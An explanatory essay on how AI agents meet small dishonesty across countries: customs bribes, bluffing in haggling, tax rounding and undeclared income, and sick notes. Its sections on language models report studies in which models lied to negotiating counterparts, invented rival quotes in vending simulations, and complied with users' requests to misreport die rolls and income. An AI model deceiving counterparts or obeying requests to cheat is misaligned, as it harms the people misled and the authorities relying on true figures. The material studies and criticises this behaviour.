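The agent should first find out what the $50 is for. It can check the shipment's documents against the customs authority's requirements and confirm that the company has paid the duty. If a certificate is missing, or the officer is offering to overlook a failed inspection, the payment is an ordinary bribe, which all three home countries' laws prohibit. The agent should also ask the broker whether the $50 is an official charge. If the customs office charges it under a published tariff and issues a receipt, the agent can pay it.

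In this case the papers are complete and the officer wants cash for himself. The port country's law applies to all three companies because the payment takes place there, and each company's home law also applies.

| Company | Law of the port country | Home country's law on bribing foreign officials |
|---|---|---|
| American | Forbidden | Probably within the exception, since releasing cleared goods is routine; a listed company must also record it accurately |
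| Australian | Forbidden | Defence available if the payment and the act are both minor and the company promptly records the details |
| British | Forbidden | Forbidden |

*How two sets of laws treat the same $50 payment.*

An agent told to follow "local law" could therefore act differently depending on what "local" means. If it means the company's home country, the agent would make the payment for the American company, make it and write the record for the Australian one, and refuse to make it for the British one. If it means the country where the payment is made, the agent would refuse all three.

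Even "home country" can mean more than one country. The UK's Bribery Act covers British citizens abroad, so a British manager who approves the payment for the American company may commit an offence under UK law. The act can also reach Australian companies that rely on Australia's defence, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry. To know which laws apply, the agent would need to know where the company is registered and does business, and the approver's nationality, but a short request rarely includes any of these details.

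These laws apply at the same time, so a payment that one law permits can still be illegal under another. The agent should decline to send the $50 for any of the three companies. It can tell the manager that the port country forbids the payment, which she may not know, without accusing her of anything.

Sending the money through the broker doesn't avoid the problem. Under the FCPA, people who are aware of a high probability that a payment will reach an official count as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it won't. Congress wrote the rule that way to cover managers who deliberately avoid finding out. An Australian company can be guilty of failing to prevent a bribe by anyone who performs services for it, even if it didn't know about or authorise the bribe (Chung, 2026, *Foreign Bribery Risk*). Its only defence is that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If the broker drops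 the subject and sends a $50 invoice for "special handling", the agent should ask what the charge covers before paying it.

Refusing may cost the company far more than $50. If storage costs $80 a day, ten days in the port cost $800, plus any losses from machines idle without the parts. The agent should give the manager that estimate and then look for a lawful way to shorten the wait. Many customs authorities offer expedited clearance for a published fee. If the port offers this for $120, the company pays more than the officer asked for but still saves most of the storage bill. The money goes to the customs office, which issues a receipt, and the country's written law allows the payment, so none of the three companies faces legal trouble at home either.

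Where no fast-track service exists, the agent can draft a letter to the officer's supervisor, list the documents and the date the company paid the duty, and request a written release date. It can ask the company's embassy or chamber of commerce whether other importers have faced the same demand, since a complaint from several companies may be harder to ignore. It can also order the next batch of parts two weeks earlier, so the company has less to lose the next time an officer asks for cash.

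The agent's answer would change if the officer threatened to hurt the company's driver. Under US law, a payment made under an imminent threat of physical harm is not a bribe, but this exception doesn't cover threats to block a contract or keep a company out of a market. Australian law may also allow a defence of duress. In that situation, the agent should help the driver get to safety, put the company in touch with its embassy, as the Justice Department advises, and keep an accurate record of any payment.

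## Untrue statements in haggling

A reservation price is the worst price at which a buyer or seller would still make the deal. Everyone who haggles has one, and many of the untruths people tell while haggling are about it. For example, the manager whose spare parts are stuck in port would be wise to keep the customs officer from learning the most she would pay to get them out.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle and the seller would take as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they have 40 to share. If they knew each other's limits, they might settle on 80, so that each gains 20. Instead, the buyer says, "I can't go above 70." If the seller believes this and they settle on 65, halfway between 60 and 70, the buyer gains 35 and the seller gains 5.

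A buyer's bluff about the most they will pay can also backfire. Suppose the buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept 80. A deal at 90 would give each of them 10, but if the buyer claims a limit below 80 and the seller believes it, the seller will walk away and both get nothing. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side knows only its own limit, no voluntary way of bargaining can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through.

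### Limits, rivals and goods

The buyer might also say, "A shop in town has the same one for 65," when no such shop exists. The seller might say the frame has never cracked, though he welded a crack in it last year. These untruths do different kinds of harm.

"I can't go above 70" is a claim about the speaker's own intentions, which can change within a minute, so an experienced seller gives it little weight. The invented shop is a claim about the rest of the market that the seller can't easily check, and it may convince him that nobody else would pay more. The lie about the frame changes what the buyer gets for the money, and it may get the buyer hurt. A buyer who keeps quiet about the 100 has not said anything untrue.

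### What the law lets negotiators say

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model code. Rule 4.1(a) of the code forbids a lawyer to knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law" to a third person, including when bargaining for a client. But the official comment on the rule, which PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes, allows some bluffing. Under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", estimates of price or value and what a party says about the settlement it would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

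The Legal Ethics Project applies the rule to a lawyer who is negotiating to buy a company. Her client will pay up to $15 a share, and an expert has valued the shares at $15. She wants to say that the business is worth only $10 a share and that $12 is "all I will offer". Both remarks are the type the comment covers. If she claimed that her expert had valued the shares at $10, she would be misreporting a document, which is much harder to pass off as an opening position.

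A 2006 opinion from the American Bar Association's ethics committee gives lawyers some leeway in negotiation but sets a limit, according to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) reports an example beyond that limit, in which a lawyer makes a false statement of material fact by overstating a cost he knows is only $20 per employee.

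Some specialists think even the leeway on price limits is narrower than lawyers assume. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily", which leaves room for exceptions, and cites two of the committee's opinions on a party's bottom line. The earlier one, from 1993, dealt with lawyers who lie during settlement talks to a judge, who, unlike an opposing negotiator, has no reason to expect a bluff.

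The model code binds only lawyers, but fraud law applies to everyone who bargains. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* points out that it can make a negotiator liable whether or not a professional body takes action. In most American states, fraud requires a knowingly false statement of material fact that the listener reasonably relies on and is harmed by. A buyer's false claim about the most they can pay rarely meets that test, because few sellers could reasonably rely on it. A lie about a rival offer can meet it. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by making up another offer. A false claim that a cracked frame is sound meets the test most clearly.

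French law treats all of this as *dol*, or deceit. Under Article 1137 of the Civil Code, summarised in Coggle's *Le dol*, a party commits deceit by creating a false impression or by deliberately hiding information it knows is decisive for the other side. When the Senate proposed changes to the article, Houlié successfully argued in *Amendement n° CL37* for keeping the rule on silence independent of any legal duty to inform. The article's one exception, in its third paragraph, is that a party may keep its own estimate of the value to itself. Under Article 1136, in the text Panthéon-Sorbonne gives its law students, merely misjudging the value of something is not a ground for cancelling the contract.

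The exception comes from a case about photographs by Édouard Baldus. A man had bought some at auction, and three years later the seller offered him more at the same price. The buyer didn't mention that they were worth far more, and the Cour de cassation (2000), France's highest civil court, ruled that he didn't have to. In a 2007 judgment, reproduced by Dalloz Étudiant, the court extended this rule to professionals. A property dealer had agreed to buy a house from a farmer turned labourer without telling him what it was worth. A lower court cancelled the agreement as disloyal, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision.

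But another chamber of the same court found deceit where a buyer of land had not disclosed that its subsoil was rich. Tournafond, a legal scholar, considers the photograph and subsoil rulings hard to reconcile. The photographer's fame was a fact about the photographs, just as the rich subsoil was a fact about the land, and it was the reason the photographs were valuable. It is therefore hard to distinguish the cases by saying that one concerned a fact and the other only an opinion about price.

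The French exception is narrower than the American one. The American comment covers a lawyer who falsely states that 70 is the limit, while the French paragraph covers only someone who stays silent about value. French courts cancel a contract only if the deceit was decisive, so a bluff at a market is unlikely to undo a sale, but the article doesn't exempt such a bluff.

### Opening prices and final prices

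The American exception depends on a convention that both sides know, and in some places every shopper knows it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who studied the market of Sefrou in Morocco, argued in *The Bazaar Economy* (1978) that buyers there find it hard to learn what goods are worth, and that they haggle partly to find out. In such a market, a first price invites a counteroffer. In a Swedish supermarket, the marked price is final, and a cashier would not expect a customer to offer less.

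Whether people haggle varies within countries as well as between them. Moroccan supermarkets charge fixed prices, and Americans haggle over houses and used cars. People in the same town have also disagreed about whether the opening price is a lie. In seventeenth-century England, where shopkeepers commonly haggled, many Quakers set a single price because they thought it dishonest to ask for more than they would accept.

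There is much less survey data on haggling than on taxes or bribes, since the World Values Survey has no question about it. The best-known questionnaire comes from Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue, who in 2000 had American business students rate bargaining tactics on a seven-point scale of appropriateness. The students were most comfortable with traditional tactics, such as hiding one's bottom line or opening with an extreme demand, and less comfortable with misrepresentation and false promises. Their ranking resembles the lawyers' rule, but we can't tell from business students in one country whether it holds elsewhere.

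The main evidence on differences between countries is a 2001 study in which the psychologist Harry Triandis and colleagues asked people from eight cultures to imagine a business negotiation. Samples from more collectivist cultures, in which people give more weight to the goals of their group, tended to be more willing to deceive. Because the participants imagined a deal between companies, the result is a poor guide to what shoppers in those places think of falsely saying "I can't go above 70".

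### How often language models bluff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the AI developer's employees let Claude agents haggle for them over real belongings in December 2025. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and no employee approved individual deals. One agent, which its owner had told to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, advertised for a bicycle, saying it had up to $100. When the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent pleaded "I ain't got much" and offered $55, and they agreed on $65. The plea could hardly mislead anyone who had read the advertisement.

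Anthropic didn't count bluffs, but it checked whether telling an agent to bargain hard got better prices. After adjusting for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for, it found that the instruction was worth about $1 per item, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

Other researchers have measured untruths directly in simulated sales, counting a statement as a "lie" if it conflicts with facts they gave the model. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) caution in *Used Car Salesbots?* that words like "honesty" are metaphors here. They had five models haggle over ten groceries, such as a kilogram of rice. Buyer and seller ran on the same model, and each had a private reservation price. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time, with a deal once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price.

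Another model then rated honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information, and 4 meant being helpful even at one's own expense. When one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the informed side scored between 1.01 and 1.26. Outright lies were rare, though one seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its minimum price by about $1 for goods that cost a few dollars. The informed side gained nothing from its misleading statements.

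| Model | Honesty of a seller that knew both limits (0–4) | That seller's share of the gain | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 64% |

*How Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that sellers fared. The gain is the distance between the two reservation prices, and 50% is an even split.*

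In these runs, the side that didn't know the other's limit made extreme offers, and the informed side made concessions. Game theory predicts the opposite, that whoever knows more gets more. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it only for its share of the gain, its honesty rating as a seller fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, it pushed the average price so high that the buyer lost money.

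Because each of the five models bargained with a copy of itself, the experiment can't show whether a less honest model would beat a more honest one. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) matched different models against each other in exercises from business-school negotiation courses. It counted false claims about one's own limit as lies, a stricter standard than the American lawyers' rule. Grok 4 told 11.3 lies per 100 messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 31.7, and Gemini 3 Pro told 39.9. Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, told 50.4 lies per 100 messages in those talks, compared with 23.3 in talks with several issues.

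Models that lied more than their opponents got a larger share, but only by about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. The lie counts are rough, since a GPT-5 judge produced them and even two trained people agreed only moderately on how many lies a transcript contained.

Studies report very different rates of deception, and much of the difference comes from how they define it. In the simulated supply deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers who valued the goods highly pretended to value them little in an average of 13.8% of their turns. In the single-round bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived more than 84% of the time without being told to. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help it win.

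Models also invent competing offers or buyers, which carries more legal risk than stating a false price limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes models that made up alternative offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. In *EvoEmo* (2025), researchers repeatedly selected the seller agents that got the best price, and the agents began using psychological pressure and mild deception. The paper treats a white lie about "another interested buyer" as a predictable result of rewarding price alone.

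Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending business to make as much money as possible, has seen deceptive bargaining come and go between versions of Claude. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deceptive tactics by that model, which also earned less than its predecessors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later model told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that didn't exist. Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 4.8's lower earnings are weak evidence that honesty costs money, since they may have had other causes. But the differences between versions suggest that these models can bargain without inventing quotes.

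### When the other side doesn't know the convention

A bluff about one's limit does little harm as long as the listener recognises it. The bicycle seller in the earlier example has a reservation price of 80. If he grew up haggling, he hears "I can't go above 70" as an opening and answers "95". If he is used to fixed prices, he may take the buyer at her word and end the conversation, so each misses a gain of 10. A seller can also mistake the truth for a bluff. If a buyer from a fixed-price background truthfully names 85 as her limit, the seller may hold out for 95 until she leaves.

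AI agents complicate this further because their reaction to a bluff seems to depend on the setting. In the grocery experiment, a model that knew only its own limit scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity when its opponent knew both limits, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, as in most real haggling, the scores mostly fell below 2. Even then, a deal can fail. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that nearly all its pairs reached agreement, but *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a conversation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller in which talks broke down after a false claim about cost. The seller refused a final price of 26, at which it would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

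People who haggle with an agent may be at a greater disadvantage than another agent would be. Someone who reads "my budget is 70" in a message from a program might reasonably assume that the program is set not to go higher. The agent may also be better at bargaining than they are. When Zhu and colleagues had business students sell a property to GPT-5, the students kept only 39.7% of the $200,000 between the two sides' limits, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of bluffing from that of other skills. People may also not notice that they got a bad deal. In one pair of Anthropic's test markets, a weaker model sold a broken bicycle for $38 and a stronger one sold the same bicycle for $65, yet participants overall rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

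Even if the listener's expectations should determine what an agent may say, the agent often can't tell what they are. It can rarely tell from a short message on a sales site where the seller learned to bargain, or whether the seller is a person.

### A used bicycle for up to 100

Suppose a user tells her agent, "I'd pay 100 for this bicycle, but tell him I can't go above 70 and that a shop has the same one for 65," but she has made up the shop.

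The agent loses little by leaving out the false limit and asking, "Would you take 70?" This proposes the same price, keeps the buyer's real limit of 100 private and lets the seller answer "85". If the seller won't go below 80, the two can still reach a deal that the bluff might have prevented.

The agent should not mention the shop, because the seller could accept less money because of an offer that doesn't exist. It can look for a real offer instead. If a similar bicycle is on sale nearby for 75, a link to the advertisement will persuade the seller better than an invented price that he can't check.

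If the user were selling the bicycle, the agent would need to ask her about its condition before describing the frame as sound. If the seller asks the most the user would pay, the agent can reply that she would rather not say. That reply isn't a false statement under the American rule or deceit under Article 1137.

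## Tax rounding and small undeclared income

Some tax authorities tell people to enter figures that are slightly wrong, in the taxpayer's favour, even though the person who signs the return usually declares that the figures are true. The authority works out the bill from those figures, so it can't disregard them as a seller can disregard a buyer's false claim that 70 is the most she can pay.

### Rounding to whole pounds, euros and dollars

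HMRC, the British tax authority, asks for whole pounds on its paper form. HMRC's *Tax Return 2018* (2017) told people to round income down and to round expenses and tax already paid up, because "it is to your benefit", and the 2024–25 form has the same wording. In Germany, the official guide to the 2025 return, *Anleitung zur Einkommensteuererklärung*, asks people to round cents to whole euros in their own favour, except where a form expressly asks for cents.

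Americans can't choose whether to round up or down. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1040 (2025)* (2026), they may report cents, but anyone who rounds must round every amount to the nearest dollar, so $1.39 becomes $1 and $2.50 becomes $3.

| | Exact amount | UK | Germany | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20,450.80 | 20,450 | 20,450 | 20,451 |
| Expenses | 3,210.20 | 3,211 | 3,211 | 3,210 |
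| Tax already paid | 1,005.30 | 1,006 | 1,006, unless the form asks for cents | 1,005 |

*The same three amounts, in local currency, after rounding under each country's instructions.*

The sums are tiny. At a tax rate of 20%, the British entries cut the taxable profit from 17,240.60 to 17,239, which saves 32p, and credit the taxpayer with 70p of tax that she never paid, so she gains £1.02. The American entries raise the profit to 17,241, and the taxpayer loses 38 cents. If an AI agent used the British method on an American return, all three entries would be wrong, even though the user would gain only about a dollar.

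Neither method is more honest, since each authority knows how its own instructions change the figures. In *26 USC 6102*, Congress let the Treasury choose between rounding to the nearest dollar and dropping the cents. If the Treasury had chosen to drop them, the correct American entries would be 20,450, 3,210 and 1,005.

Americans who add several amounts to fill in one line must include the cents and round only the total. Interest payments of $100.40 and $200.40 come to $300.80, so the entry is $301, but rounding each payment first would give $300. HMRC's advice is for paper forms, so an agent filing online should follow the on-screen instructions. HMRC says 97% of people already file online.

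### Round numbers that are really guesses

Rounding expenses of £3,210.20 up to £3,211 changes a known amount by less than a pound. Someone who enters £3,300 without adding up the receipts is estimating, probably in their own favour. At a 20% tax rate, the first entry saves 16p and the second saves £17.96.

HMRC accepts estimates if the filer discloses them. The form has a box to mark if any figures are provisional or estimated, just above the declaration that the return is "correct and complete to the best of my knowledge and belief". People who are missing a document at the deadline can therefore file on time with their best figure and send in the final one when they have it.

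Many people evidently don't follow up. *HMRC ‘nudge’ letters* (2026), guidance from LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, reports that HMRC looked through 2024–25 returns filed early for provisional or suspiciously round figures and wrote to some of the people who had filed them. HMRC asked them to check the figures and amend the return if the final amounts were different. Anyone who had marked the box had to amend the return to remove the mark, even if the provisional figure was right.

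A round figure may be accurate. A gardener who charged £50 for each of 26 visits earned exactly £1,300 and doesn't need to amend the return. But HMRC may open an enquiry into an unamended return, so LITRG suggests that people who are sure of their figures phone HMRC anyway. If an enquiry finds mistakes, HMRC will probably charge penalties, plus interest on any unpaid tax.

An agent filling in a tax return can't tell from "put 1,300" whether the number is a total or a guess, so it should ask before submitting the form.

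### Which small earnings people have to declare

In the UK, the first £1,000 a year of self-employment income, counted before expenses, is normally free of tax. HMRC notes on the tax return that people with no more than this may not need to fill in the self-employment pages. There is a similar £1,000 limit for rental income.

Most German employees pay tax through their wages, and many never have to file a return. According to the *Anleitung zur Einkommensteuererklärung*, they must file if they have more than €410 a year of other income, after expenses, from which no wage tax was withheld. Employees below this limit may still have to file for another reason, such as having worked for two employers at once. The limit doesn't apply to people without wages, who have to file if they have taxable income.

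The United States has no comparable allowance for small earnings. The IRS requires people who file to report all income that the law doesn't exempt, including tips they didn't report to their employer and the value of noncash tips, such as tickets. People with at least $400 of net earnings from self-employment must file a return even if their income is otherwise too low to require one.

| Employee's extra cash income in a year, with no expenses | UK (£) | Germany (€) | US ($) |
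|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Normally no need to declare it | No need to file because of it | Report it |
| 900 | Normally no need to declare it | File a return that includes it | Report it and pay self-employment tax too |

*How the three countries treat an employee with a small cash job on the side.*

Some American limits only determine when someone else has to document a person's income. A family that paid a cleaner less than $2,800 in 2025 didn't have to give her a wage statement, and payment apps have to report a seller's payments to the IRS only above $20,000 and 200 transactions. The cleaner and the seller still have to report the money, but an agent could easily misread these limits as permission to leave it out.

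Hiding income also doesn't always reduce income tax. For 2025, Americans who qualify can deduct up to $25,000 of tips from their taxable income, but only if they report the tips. A waiter who conceals $3,000 in tips may be breaking the law to avoid income tax he wouldn't have owed, although he would still owe Social Security tax on the tips.

### Why people pay tax nobody can check

Economists use the term *tax morale* for people's willingness to pay tax for reasons other than the money they would lose if caught. Suppose someone owes 180 in tax on 900 of cash earnings, one return in a hundred gets an audit that would uncover the earnings, and the penalty equals the unpaid tax. Hiding the earnings saves 180 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 180 in the other, for an average gain of 176.40. If people considered only this arithmetic, almost everyone would cheat.

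For most income, the tax authority doesn't need an audit, because employers and banks send it the figures. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues analysed a Danish experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that someone else had reported but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Most people's high compliance on their wages is therefore weak evidence of their tax morale, and whether they declare cash from a weekend job is a better test.

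People's trust in government seems to affect how much of this income they declare. Surveys in many countries find that people who trust their government more are less tolerant of tax cheating, but that could be because law-abiding people are more trusting. Julie Berry Cullen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion* (2021) by studying changes of president. Americans trust the administration more, and like its spending better, when their own party holds the presidency. When an election brought a county's favoured party to power, residents reported more taxable income, mainly in the categories that are easy to hide. A local boom would probably have raised wages too, which are harder to hide, so greater honesty is the more likely explanation.

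The evidence on whether government spending affects people's willingness to pay tax is less consistent. In the 1990s, Minnesota sent some taxpayers a letter about the services their taxes pay for. Marsha Blumenthal and colleagues (2001) found that it had little or no effect on the income they reported. Matias Giaccobasso and colleagues later ran an experiment in Dallas County, Texas, that corrected homeowners' beliefs about how much of their property tax goes to schools. Parents of children in public schools were less likely to contest their tax bills if they learned that the schools' share was larger than they had thought. Contesting a bill is legal, so this measures reluctance to pay rather than cheating. Perhaps people ignore general reminders but respond when the money visibly benefits them.

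These three American studies compare people under one tax system, so they can't explain why 97% of Japanese respondents but only 52% of Filipinos rejected tax cheating in the World Values Survey. Differences in trust may be part of the reason. None of the studies could settle whether a corrupt state excuses evasion, because that is a moral question.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Much of the evidence on tax morale comes from people who filled in their own returns or signed ones that an accountant had prepared. With an AI agent, the user can ask for a result without typing a false number, and the agent may be more obliging than an accountant. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) covers both the people who give the instructions and the agents that carry them out. Its 13 experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according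 to a summary of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the work.

They began with a version of the die-roll task that Gächter and Schulz used in 23 countries. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Because the rolls appeared on the screen this time, the researchers could identify each person who cheated.

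In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Others chose whether the program learned from example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

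| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example reports | About 50% |
| Set the dial | About 15% |

*Honesty in the die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues.*

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was nearly the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. That fits the results, although the dial may exaggerate the effect. Any position other than full accuracy counted as cheating, so the 85% would include anyone who moved the dial one notch to see what would happen, along with those who asked for maximum profit.

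The next experiments tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people instruct chatbots. About 390 participants each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask the chatbot for significantly more than the human. But when an instruction called for all sixes, GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time and human agents 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so those who refused gave up money.

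To check whether people had worded their requests to the chatbot more persuasively, the researchers gave each type of agent the instructions meant for the other. GPT-4 still cheated on request, and many of the humans still refused.

### The tax version of the experiment

The same team then replaced the dice with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare it, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 and declared nothing kept the 35 cents that would have gone to the charity. Each participant wrote one instruction for a human and another for a machine. The team removed suspected bots and people whose instructions made no sense, which left 695 participants.

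On average, participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Of the 1,390 instructions, 145 asked the agent to declare nothing, and Köbis and colleagues report how the agents responded to those.

| Agent | Declared all the income | Declared part of it | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
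| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

*What agents did when the instruction was to declare nothing.*

Humans and machines in this experiment were equally likely to file an honest return, at 35%. The figures most often quoted, 26% for humans and 61% for machines, make machines look more than twice as willing to cheat, but the difference is in how much they cheated. Humans who cheated often went only part of the way, perhaps because they wanted to please the writer without taking everything from the Red Cross. Machines rarely did this, so they took more from the charity.

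### What guardrails changed

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, alongside GPT-4, on the requests for full cheating. With no added warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of those requests in the die-roll task and the others with 98%. Compliance was lower in the tax task, but all four models still complied more than half the time. The researchers suggest that mentioning tax reminds the models of well-known rules.

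The researchers then tried three warnings. A general one said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A second said that inaccurate reporting in this task is dishonest, and a third, stricter one said that the model was "not permitted" to misreport under any circumstances. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it, or at the end of the user's message.

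The strict ban at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. On the die rolls, GPT-4 became mostly honest under every warning, but the three newer models still cheated most of the time under every warning except the ban. In the tax task, any warning at the end of the user's message made every model except Llama 3.3 mostly honest. Telling the models in the system prompt that reporting income inaccurately is dishonest had no significant effect.

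Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because nobody can write a separate ban for every kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one. Both points are fair for a general-purpose chatbot. A company that sells a tax-filing agent is better placed because it knows the task, and its software can add "you are not permitted to misreport income" to each message without asking the user.

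Every model in the study dates from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers ran the guardrail tests in January 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents on sale in late 2026. The effect of vague instructions on people may well last longer, since it doesn't depend on the model.

The team recruited all the participants from the United States through the online platform Prolific and, for nearly all the experiments, tried to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. The experiments can't show how often people in Japan, Nigeria or the Philippines would ask an agent to cheat, or how often human agents there would refuse. If human agents elsewhere refused less often, the gap between people and machines would be smaller. The researchers leave such cultural differences for future work. The tax also went to a charity that participants rated 5.7 out of 7, so the experiment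 couldn't test how people instruct an agent when they distrust the government that gets the money. The researchers also didn't vary the user's country in the requests to the models.

### A British return with £1,300 in cash

Suppose an employee in Leeds writes to her agent, "Do my tax return and keep the bill as low as you can. Leave out the gardening, it was only about 1,300 in cash." The agent can try to keep her bill low without cheating, but leaving out the gardening would make the return false, because £1,300 is over the £1,000 limit.

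The agent should first ask whether £1,300 is the exact total and what she spent on the work. If she spent £150 on fuel and tools, she could deduct that and pay tax on £1,150. British law also lets her deduct the £1,000 allowance instead of her expenses, leaving £300 to tax. At the 20% rate, that cuts her tax on the gardening from £230 to £60. Hiding the income would save her the remaining £60 but risk a penalty.

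If she can't work out the exact total, the agent can enter her best estimate and mark the box for estimated figures. She normally has 12 months after the January filing deadline to correct the estimate. The agent should tell her this when it files the return, and offer to go through her messages with customers and add up the visits.

In Germany, if an employee earned €1,300 from gardening and had €150 in costs, her profit would be €740 over the €410 limit and she would have to file. In the United States, she would report the $1,300, deduct the $150 and pay self-employment tax on the rest. If the gardening had brought in only £300, a British user could lawfully leave it out, and an agent that refused to leave it out would be applying the American rule to a British return.

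## Sick notes and short absences from work

An employee who calls in sick is often the only person who knows whether it's true, and a two-day cold can't be verified months later. An employer can accept the employee's own statement of illness, known as self-certification, or ask for a doctor's certificate. Countries differ in how many days self-certification covers and in how much pay depends on it.

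### Who has to prove an illness, and from which day

British employees can self-certify sickness for up to seven days in a row, including weekends and public holidays, according to the government guide *Taking sick leave*. After that they need a "fit note" from a doctor, nurse, pharmacist, occupational therapist or physiotherapist. For a shorter illness, the employer can ask the employee to confirm it on a form or by email when they return, but the employee doesn't have to provide medical evidence, according to *Getting a fit note or self-certifying* by Acas, Britain's public advisory service on employment.

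In Germany, an employee who is ill for more than three calendar days must have a medical certificate by the next working day. The statute, which Landeszahnärztekammer Baden-Württemberg's *FAQ Arbeitsrecht* quotes for dental practices, also lets the employer ask for one sooner. *Umfrage*, an article on a German benefits-advice site, describes a 2012 Federal Labour Court ruling that employers don't need to suspect anything to do so. Handwerkskammer Frankfurt-Rhein-Main's *Arbeitnehmerpflichten bei Krankheit* (2025) explains that employers have retrieved the certificate electronically from the employee's health insurer since 2023. The employee still has to report the illness and its likely length at once.

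Norwegian law entitles employees to at least three calendar days of self-certified sick leave at a time, up to four times a year, according to *Self-certification (egenmelding)* from Nav, the country's welfare agency. Employers can extend this to 16 days. They can withdraw the right if they have reasonable grounds to think an absence was not due to illness, but they must let the employee respond first and must reconsider after six months. A German employer can demand a certificate from the first day without giving a reason, so Norwegian employees have more protection against an employer's unsupported suspicion.

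Dutch employees normally don't get a certificate from their own doctor. If the employer doubts the illness or the absence continues, a company doctor judges whether the employee can work. The employer may ask about the likely length of the absence, a contact address and unfinished work, but privacy rules forbid asking what is wrong with the employee or what caused it.

The United States has no general federal right to paid sick leave in private companies. A 1993 federal law gives employees of larger companies unpaid leave for serious illnesses, but it doesn't cover an ordinary cold, so the rules for short absences come from states, cities and employers. In New York City, for example, employers can ask for a doctor's note only if an employee uses sick leave for more than three workdays in a row. Where no such law applies, an employer can generally require a note for a single day's absence.

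These differences affect even an ordinary cold that lasts from Thursday to Monday. A British employee needs no proof for a five-day illness. A German employee who works Monday to Friday must provide a certificate on the Monday. A Norwegian may need one, depending on whether the employer has extended self-certification. A Norwegian six weeks into a new job would need one from the first day, because employees qualify for sick pay after four weeks but can self-certify only after two months.

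### What a day off sick costs

| Country | Pay on the first days of illness | Unpaid waiting days |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | At least £123.25 a week or 80% of earnings, whichever is lower | None since 6 April 2026 |
| Germany | Normal pay, for up to six weeks | None |
| Norway | Normal pay, up to NOK 780,960 a year | None |
| Netherlands | At least 70% of pay | Up to two, if the contract or collective agreement says so |
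| United States | Depends on the state, city and employer | Depends on the employer and local law |

*Legal minimums for employees who have been in the job long enough to qualify. Many employers pay more.*

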